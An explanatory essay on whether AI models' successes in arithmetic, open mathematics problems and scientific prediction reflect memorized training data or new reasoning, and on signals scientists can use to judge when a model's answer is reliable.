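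A language model's accuracy on an arithmetic problem can depend on whether the problem is written in digits or words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,000 problems in both formats to 13 models with up to 32 billion weights and no training as chat assistants. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

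To find out why, the researchers identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most for sums in digits and checked how much the model used them on each worded problem. The model almost always got a problem wrong when it barely used these neurons, and did better but still often failed when it used them more. So these models often had a working method for addition but did not apply it to the worded problems. A tester who saw only the low scores might have concluded that the models had memorized a list of written sums and could not add.

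To test for contamination, a tester can give a model the start of a published benchmark problem and check whether it completes the problem word for word. A match suggests contamination but does not prove it. *Reason to Rote* cites work in which models reproduced passages that were not in their training data. Tiwari and colleagues' ratio can show whether a completion is just common text.

Sun and colleagues deleted the final question from GSM8K problems, and the models still gave the expected answer 20–40% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models had memorized the problems or matched them to familiar patterns. But many of the missing questions are easy to guess. If someone in a story buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, the question is probably about profit. Deleting the question from newly written stories would show how often models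 can reach the expected answer by guessing what was asked.

New problems are the best control when the training data are not public. O'Brien and colleagues describe one such set, GSM1K, which matched GSM8K in style and difficulty, but models scored lower on it. They also cite evidence that contamination can spread indirectly, when one model overfits to a test and developers train a second model on its outputs. A search of the second model's training data would then find no copy of the test, even though the test had affected its score.

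## When AI solves an open mathematics problem, was the proof already known?

Unsolved problems should be the best protection against contamination, because a model can't memorize a solution that doesn't exist. But it is hard to know that no solution exists, since one may appear in an old journal, in unfamiliar notation, or in a paper about something else.

Much of the evidence concerns questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed across more than 1,000 papers. In 2023, Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved. According to Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

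### Published solutions to "open" problems

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had resolved ten Erdős problems that a website listed as open. All ten already had published solutions, which GPT-5 had found. This was useful because the website was out of date, but it was retrieval rather than new mathematics.

A similar mistake followed at Christmas. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. Barreto posted the proof, saying it was probably the first time a language model had solved, entirely by itself, an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

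Some solutions are even harder to find. Problem 1089 follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that it solved Erdős's problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What Aletheia found

Feng and colleagues ran into these difficulties on a larger scale. In December 2025, they gave the 700 problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia checks its own proofs, and 212 of its answers passed that check. Mathematicians then reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but 50 of the correct ones answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The 13 that remained fall into four classes:

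| Class | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous solution | Aletheia gave the first known correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Aletheia gave the first known correct answer to one of several questions in the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia produced a correct solution, and reviewers later found another in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
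| Literature identification | Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

These classes are provisional. Two versions of the paper put problem 935 in different classes, and the version of February 5, 2026 lists it as a rediscovery. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four, and every reduction came from sorting out the earlier literature, not from a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues call their count an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people had also discovered the remaining four solutions but thought them too minor to publish. Their experts think none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

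### Rediscovery or recall?

For the four rediscoveries, Feng and colleagues read the log of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not taken the solution directly from the publication. This is a reasonable check for run-time retrieval, but it can't rule out memorization, because the training data may have included the paper itself, or lecture notes and later articles that repeat its argument. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism." It may not appear in a model's written reasoning, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the method inside the network.

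Comparing an AI's proof with the published one can help show whether the model reproduced it. An AI solved problem 281, which turned out to have a published solution already, but its argument was different, so the model had not simply reproduced that proof. A matching argument is harder to interpret. For problem 397, GPT-5.2 Pro and the proof system Aristotle together found the same simple counterexample as Aletheia. Aletheia and the pair may both have learned it from the Chinese competition problem, or it may just be the natural thing to try.

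The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the published proof, but the developer would have to remove the original publication and everything that repeats its idea. A cheaper test is to change the problem so that the published argument no longer works but another one does. Failure would suggest that the model relied on the published argument, although the model could also fail because the new problem is harder.

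### Tao's range of contamination

Most of these cases need a finer distinction than "already known" or "new". In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of a degree of contamination by prior literature. Adamczewski and Bloom summarize the range in *FrontierMath Erdős*. At one end, the training data contain the solution and the model reproduces it. Toward the other end, the model applies or recombines known results and techniques, sometimes in ways that amount to legitimate research.

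Feng and colleagues' comments on individual Erdős problems make it possible to fill in some of the range:

| Relation to earlier work | Example |
|---|---|
| A nearly identical problem has a known solution | 397, the variant of a competition problem |
| The proof closely follows an earlier argument | 728 and 729, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved with arguments resembling work by Carl Pomerance |
| Published theorems give the answer almost immediately | 652 |
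| The proof uses a classical idea but no known proof seems to have inspired it directly | 1051 |

Human proofs cover most of the same range, and a proof that applies an old theorem to a new question can still be worth publishing. But only the first row is lookup in a strong sense. The other rows require the model to identify which known ideas are relevant and adapt them to the problem.

Tao also complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, and rarely make clear how much a mathematician guided the model. Without a count of the failures, readers can't tell whether a model solved one problem out of five or one out of five thousand.

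### Choosing the problems in advance

Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, and Bloom designed their benchmark to address these complaints. From the 652 problems still open on the website in August 2026, Bloom chose 65 that seemed especially interesting and difficult, which became 68 separate conjectures. A human solution to any of them would have to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

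Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 working hours. It works without human help or internet access, but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report the results for all 68 conjectures, including the failures.

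A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which they report separately. Counting all attempts, it resolved five. (In the table, a graph is a network of points joined by edges.)

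| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colors if every finite part is nearly two-colorable, however strict the meaning of "nearly"? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Take the sums of all pairs from n whole numbers. Must the number of primes that divide them grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
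| 548 | Does every graph with enough edges, by a specific formula, contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Can the number of edges a graph can have while avoiding some two-colorable pattern grow as any rational power of n from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the required property, and their maximum is half of 2⁴. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have it, with a maximum of 7. For large sets of n numbers, the best previous construction reduced the maximum to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the maximum can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

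No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known when Bloom chose them. An overlooked solution is less likely here than for an obscure Erdős problem, because specialists had worked on most of these questions for decades and would probably have noticed one.

GPT-6 Astra's four proofs for problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, which show that the number of primes grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), respectively. A model reproducing one stored proof would be more likely to give the same argument each time. For problems 1 and 74, the true answer was the opposite of what Erdős had expected, so repeating the literature's best guess would have given the wrong answer.

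None of this rules out recombination. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that it will take time to understand how the proof of problem 571 relates to earlier work. By contrast, the proof of problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, is short. It counts certain orderings of the graph's points in two ways and compares the totals.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra on 56 of the other 63 conjectures, two to five times each, and it resolved none of them in 172 attempts. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. In some of the failed attempts, the model may have had the right mathematical idea but relied on standard theorems missing from Lean's library, and run out of money while proving them.

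First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, controls for contamination by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have never published or posted online. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems, and expert referees passed at least one answer on 7 of the 10 problems.

### The unit distance counterexample

The benchmark's problems were difficult, but the best individual evidence against pure lookup comes from proofs whose ideas specialists have examined. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the first historically significant proof of this kind in May 2026.

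In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and mathematicians generally believed him. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit.

The proof used well-established tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. According to Quanta Magazine, no one had successfully applied these ideas to this problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a human had submitted it. In a comment quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he also said that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans," but he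 thought that no human should receive credit for the solution itself.

This is sophisticated recombination. The follow-up work also suggests that the connection was new to experts. Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved the result. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture of Erdős, about sums and products of real numbers. If the connection had been common knowledge, someone would probably have used it sooner.

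### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many rules, each linking two variables so that a value for one leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. This means that a fast method for distinguishing them would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. In 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker, related statement, the 2-to-2 games theorem.

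OpenAI released an AI proof of the full conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a version in Lean. That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

That is stronger evidence than a failed literature search, because a specialist could recognize an old construction even in new notation. The proof still depends on earlier results, because showing that a problem is NP-hard requires converting another problem, already known to be hard, into it.

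### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. It has an equivalent form about prime numbers. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. We would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error always stays roughly within the square root of the range, which here is 1,000.

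AI systems had already made progress on the Riemann Hypothesis during 2026. Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude, drawing on decades of human research, had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions a later AI proof that every relevant zero lies within 3/8 of the line where the hypothesis places it. Mathematicians had long known only that the distance was less than 1/2.

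On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people had ever written. Claude therefore cannot have copied a proof of this size from published Lean code.

A human proof was in preparation, but it doesn't explain the result either. Alessandro Masullo had privately shared a draft of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but it did not become public until hours after the announcement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in the draft within hours.

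Torres cites Tao's first impression that Alpöge's proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields, and on arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it used most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof also depended more on a person than the other recent AI results did. Quanta Magazine says it seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, and Torres describes months of guided work with Claude.

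It is still unclear what the proof added besides the result. Alpöge released no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and specialists could not make sense of the short outline on his website. Williams thinks it is impossible to say yet whether the proof contains ideas that would help elsewhere, and Aaronson expects that distilling it will take years. So the Riemann proof is strong evidence that the AI did not recall a finished proof, but weaker evidence than the unit distance counterexample of how good the new ideas are.

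### A correct proof can still have an uncertain origin

A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before it, regardless of where the steps came from. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day of Alpöge's release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers compared its final theorem with the standard formal statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. The Riemann hypothesis would still be true even if Claude had taken half of the argument from a forgotten thesis.

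The forgotten thesis would still matter for credit, and a checker can't look for one. Feng and colleagues found searching for earlier solutions the hardest part of their project, harder than checking the proofs. Experts met the same problem with another OpenAI result, released on October 26, 2026, which proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.

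Ideas can also pass between people without going through a model's training data, and a search of that data could not settle a dispute about what people told one another. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that, hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had written about his interactions with OpenAI and his own progress with Alpöge. Their work built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumors about where OpenAI's proof came from and the company's denial of all the allegations.

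Even the written version of a proof may be a poor guide to where its ideas came from. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written proof that accompanied it. A historian tracing the ideas in the written proof could therefore be studying an argument that the computer never checked.

Knowing where a proof came from also helps predict what the model will do next. A system that recalls published solutions should do well on neglected problems and badly on those that experts have studied closely but not solved. Aletheia's results in December 2025 fit this pattern fairly well, since nine of its 13 successes already had solutions in the literature. GPT-6 Astra resolved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which does not fit the pattern.

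A system that recombines known techniques should get further, but mainly on problems where the necessary tools exist and nobody has combined them yet. The unit distance counterexample fits that description, and perhaps the Riemann proof does too. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If readers of the 17 million lines find mostly familiar methods arranged at great length, similar successes should be most likely where number theory or another field has already developed most of the tools. Finding a new kind of mathematics there would be a reason to expect success on problems that still lack those tools.

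## When should a scientist rely on a model's answer?

Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar cases right and 20% of unfamiliar ones. On a benchmark in which 85% of the cases are familiar, it scores

0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 20% = 79.5%

If 80% of a scientist's cases are unfamiliar to the same model, it is right only 34% of the time (0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 20%). The benchmark score is accurate for the benchmark's mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, which differs from the scientist's.

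These numbers are invented, but real benchmarks have the same problem. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) tested models that predict how tightly a drug binds to its target. For each of seven proteins, the researchers retrained the models without any complex that had a similar pocket. The retrained models still scored very well on the field's standard benchmark, but consistently worse on the proteins with unfamiliar pockets.

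If the scientist could tell which cases were familiar, they could use the model only for those and be right 90% of the time. Real warning signs are less reliable. For example, a warning sign might clear 80% of familiar cases but also mistakenly clear 20% of unfamiliar ones. The model would then be right on 87% of the cleared cases in the benchmark, but only 55% of those in the scientist's own work. Like the model, a warning sign can therefore do well on a benchmark and worse in the scientist's own work, because a smaller share of the cases there are familiar.

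### The model's own confidence

Many scientific models give a confidence score with each answer. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on seven co-folding models, using complexes from Runs N' Poses with 25 predictions for each. Picking the prediction with the highest confidence gave a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random. For about three quarters of the complexes, the 25 predictions were all right or all wrong, so the choice made no difference.

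Confidence was more useful for deciding which complexes' predictions to trust. Given one correct and one incorrect top prediction from different complexes, the correct one had the higher confidence about 76% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The figure was 80% for the complexes least similar to the training data, so the ranking was no worse there. But a ranking doesn't show how many answers are right, so where most predictions fail, even one with a high score may have a substantial chance of being wrong.

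Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, trained three kinds of error predictor for two networks and tested how well they ranked the networks' errors and estimated their size. The networks were machine-learned interatomic potentials, which estimate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them much faster than density functional theory (DFT). On crystals like those in the training data, the best predictors had a rank correlation of about 0.64 with the actual errors, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

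They then tested the predictors on seven datasets unlike the training data, all of molecules sticking to surfaces. The correlation ranged from below zero to 0.76. A negative value means the network tended to make larger errors where the predicted errors were smaller. With a better network and more varied training data, each kind of predictor still had a negative correlation on one dataset, down from three or four.

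The predicted sizes of the errors were even less reliable. A 90% error bar should contain the true value 90% of the time, and developers can rescale error bars until this holds on a set of withheld cases. This method, *conformal prediction*, works only if new cases resemble the withheld ones. On the surface datasets, some predictors had an average miscalibration above 0.35 on a scale that ends at 0.5, compared with as little as 0.005 on familiar crystals. A chemist studying unfamiliar systems could use these predictors to decide which results to check first, but shouldn't trust the error bars. Further training on examples from the hardest new datasets made the correlations positive, so a few measurements of the new systems can help.

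### Distance from the training data

Chemists call the range of cases in which they trust a model its *applicability domain*. The simplest way to define it is to draw a boundary around the training data and trust the model on everything inside. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, point out that if the training points lie on a circle, the boundary also encloses the empty middle. They instead place a small hump over each training point and add up the humps. A new case is outside the domain if the total at its position is too low.

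To choose the cutoff, they compare the model's error with the natural spread of the property:

relative error = (typical prediction error) / (standard deviation of the true values)

A model with a relative error of 1 is no better than guessing the average every time. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) used a stricter limit of 0.5 to screen candidate materials. Schultz and colleagues found that cases far from the training data generally had larger errors and less reliable error bars, so users can check this distance to identify predictions whose error bars are likely to be unreliable.

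The weakness of checking similarity to the training data is that the result depends on the measure used. In Broster and colleagues' test, protein sequence similarity separated correct from incorrect predictions little better than guessing. Similarity of pocket and pose did much better, but calculating it requires the measured pose. Even that measure was badly misleading for some complexes. Complex 7LY6 had a similarity of only 4.6 out of 100 to anything in the training data, yet every model tested got all 25 poses right. Complex 7UY4 had a similarity of 90.2, but four of the six models got none right.

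A distance measure also needs reference data to compare against. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes free software with 11 ways to define an applicability domain for molecules, and all of them require the training data, which users of a closed model don't have.

### Agreement among repeated predictions

Broster and colleagues found a better signal in the 25 predictions themselves. If a model keeps putting the ligand in the same place, it is more likely to be right. Their CORE score takes each pose and finds the three other poses closest to it. With δ for each of these 75 distances,

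CORE = 1 − (1/75) Σ min(δ, 2 Å) / 2 Å

The score is 0.9 if every pose has three others 0.2 Å away, and 0 if no pose has another within 2 Å. The table compares the score with other signals. The first column of numbers shows how often a correct prediction ranks above an incorrect one.

| Signal | Correct ranked above incorrect | Correct in highest-scoring tenth | Correct in lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
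| CORE score | 86.6% | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| Confidence in the protein–ligand contacts | 75.7% | 92.1% | 27.3% |
| Similarity to known ligands | 68.9% | 80.8% | 24.9% |

On the least familiar complexes, the CORE score still ranked the correct prediction above the incorrect one 85.3% of the time. When the score was high but similarity to the training data was low, 82.4% of top predictions were correct. When the score was low but similarity was high, only 30.7% were. The average distance between poses did nearly as well as CORE (84.8%), so a user doesn't need the exact formula.

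The score measures one model's confidence, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong. For 7UY4, Chai-1 produced a tight cluster of poses with a score of 0.885, but none of them was correct. The typical error was 2.23 Å, slightly above the 2 Å limit. The score may also become less reliable as models improve, because some ligands move between several poses, and a model that reproduced this movement would get a low score for a good prediction.

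### Can different models share a remembered error?

Checking an answer with a second model is more useful when the two models rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two models are each right on 20% of unfamiliar cases, independently of each other, so both are right on 4% and both are wrong on 64%. If they give the same wrong answer in 1% of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on has an 86% chance of being right. If they do so in 30% of those cases, the chance falls to 17%.

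Models trained on the same data can share errors. Dobles and colleagues found that Boltz-2 made the same mistake as Pearl with the inhibitor of the SARS-CoV-2 enzyme. Both models also wrongly placed an inhibitor of a stress-hormone receptor in a pocket that ligands often occupy in the training data. A chemist who took the models' agreement as confirmation would have been wrong in both cases.

Models can share an error without having memorized it. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) compared three interatomic potentials on 1,000 compounds. For more than 90% of the compounds, all three predicted forces between atoms that were too weak, so averaging their predictions would not have removed the error. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) reports that networks trained only on a different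 dataset had less of this bias, and that further training on the older kind of data brought some of it back. Checking an answer against a second model is therefore more useful when that model was trained on different data than when it differs only in design.

Agreement between models may mean even less far from the training data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of 59 models. On materials similar to the training data, the best models had similar representations, while weak models differed from one another. On very different structures, nearly all the models had much the same representation, which contained little information. Two models could then agree because neither could distinguish the new case from others. However, the study compared activations, and models with similar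 activations can still give different answers.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong.

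Voting among models doesn't solve the problem of when to rely on an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

### Physical checks

Software can reject a pose in which atoms overlap or bonds have impossible lengths. Passing such a check is only weak evidence that a pose is right, because a wrong pose can be physically possible, as Boltz-1x's errors on unfamiliar complexes show. Failing is stronger evidence of a problem, but it isn't conclusive. Broster and colleagues found that, among complexes for which all 25 predictions were in the right place, about 5% had no prediction that passed every check.

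A more informative check is to recalculate the answer with a method that doesn't learn from examples, as GNoME's developers did with density functional theory (DFT). But a network trained on DFT results also learns DFT's errors, which only an experiment can expose.

### What it costs to find out

A signal doesn't have to be very good if the answers are easy to check. A scientist needs about 1.3 tests for each success at 79.5% accuracy, and about 2.9 at 34%. When a computer can check a formal proof, the extra failures use some computing time but don't mislead anyone. For a predicted crystal, a laboratory has to make and measure it, and showing that the result is new takes more work, as the A-Lab dispute showed. Testing a predicted protein function may take months of experiments on living cells.

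How strictly a scientist should filter a model's predictions depends on how long each one takes to test. When Broster and colleagues kept only the half of predictions with the highest CORE scores, the share that were correct rose from 61.3% to 87.3%. But about 35% of the discarded half were also correct, so filtering removed nearly three in ten of the correct predictions. Such a strict filter makes sense when each test takes a month, but not when it takes a minute.

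Testing is already falling behind. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026). Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. In the same study, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users.

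One response is to have a language model choose which ideas to test. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers. They gave three language models the same task. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The scientists' ratings are an imperfect standard, because the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own and nobody tested the hypotheses. A small model trained on these ratings did better. In biology, it picked the scientist's preferred idea in 62% to 69% of pairs, while peer reviewers in a separate dataset agreed with one another about 61% of the time.

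People sometimes have to act on a model's advice before they can test it. An engineer who asks whether a dam will survive tonight's flood won't know if the model was right until it is too late to act. The engineer has to decide using the evidence available beforehand, which is weakest when the flood is unlike any on record.

### Advice from general language models

A chemist using a specialized model may at least know what kind of data it was trained on. Someone who asks a general language model for advice usually can't see whether the training text contained the same question, a similar one with a different answer, or nothing relevant, and can't infer this from how fluent the reply is.

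In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat.

A scientist wants lookup when the question has an established answer. For the melting point of a common salt, a handbook value is better than a fresh derivation. If the model also gives a source, the scientist can check whether the value is there and under what conditions it applies. GPT-5 was useful in this way when it found published solutions to Erdős problems.

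Recalling a memorized answer is also risky when conditions change. A melting point measured at atmospheric pressure may be badly wrong deep inside the Earth, and the model gives the number without warning. Questions that need several facts about a particular case are also riskier. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, language models matched or beat physicians on factual questions about prenatal diagnosis, but on descriptions of individual patients, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind the chief physician.

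A model's answer is especially risky to rely on when the question resembles a famous one. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. But if the host offers the switch only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested language models on well-known probability puzzles and on disguised versions with the same structure. The models were nearly perfect on most of the originals, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. The test also included a Monty Hall variant in which the right choice was to stay.

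*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models plain questions written in the style of riddles. The models treated about half of the questions as if they contained a trick, although none did. Results varied a lot between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually interpreted the questions correctly as plain ones.

A user can check whether a model is recalling a memorized answer by rewording the question so that it no longer resembles a famous case. The answer should stay the same. The user can also try a counterfactual input, which changes a fact the answer depends on, and see whether the answer changes as it should. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the answer is right.

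### What developers could disclose

A single benchmark score hides the information that the scientist in the opening example needed. If a developer published accuracy separately for cases at different distances from the training data, users could estimate their own accuracy:

expected accuracy = Σ (share of the user's cases at that distance) × (accuracy at that distance)

This works only if users can measure the distance. Developers who can't release their training data could offer a tool that returns the closest training examples, or just how close they are. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes something similar for 33 properties of materials. Its online models use Schultz and colleagues' method to mark each prediction as inside or outside their domain.

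Such a tool would be harder to build for a general language model, because nobody has a good measure of how close two arguments are. The model's developer could still publish the training data's cutoff date, say whether an answer came from a search, and report failed attempts as well as successes. A company that reports accuracy on unfamiliar cases will look worse than a competitor that doesn't, so journals and large customers may have to ask for that figure.

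### Is a good track record enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. By the same reasoning, a scientist could trust a model that has been right often enough, without knowing how it works. Gambhir and colleagues accept this for a black box that speeds up an existing simulation, as long as it reproduces the simulation's results and users know where it stops working. For a scientific discovery, they think researchers must also understand the model well enough to check the result and connect it to existing knowledge.

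The main objection is that a track record applies only to similar cases. The model in the opening example did achieve 79.5% accuracy, but that figure was useless to a scientist whose cases were mostly unfamiliar. A defender of track records can reply that the scientist should keep their own, which is often easy. If the scientist tests the model on 20 typical cases and it gets 7 right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 15% to 59%, which rules out 79.5%.

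A model's record of accuracy on similar cases can't help with conditions that nobody has tested. A known mechanism is more useful there, just as the pendulum formula still works on the Moon. But researchers don't understand most scientific models that well. They still disagree about how small networks do modular addition, and they can explain how ESMFold predicts hairpins better than how it predicts whole proteins.

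For now, a scientist can usually learn more about whether to rely on a model from 20 well-chosen tests than from what researchers know about its mechanism. The tests should include some of the least familiar cases the scientist expects to meet, since a random sample may contain too few of them. If no test is possible before a decision, as with the dam, the model can still suggest ways the dam might fail, but the engineer should base the decision on a calculation whose limits are known.
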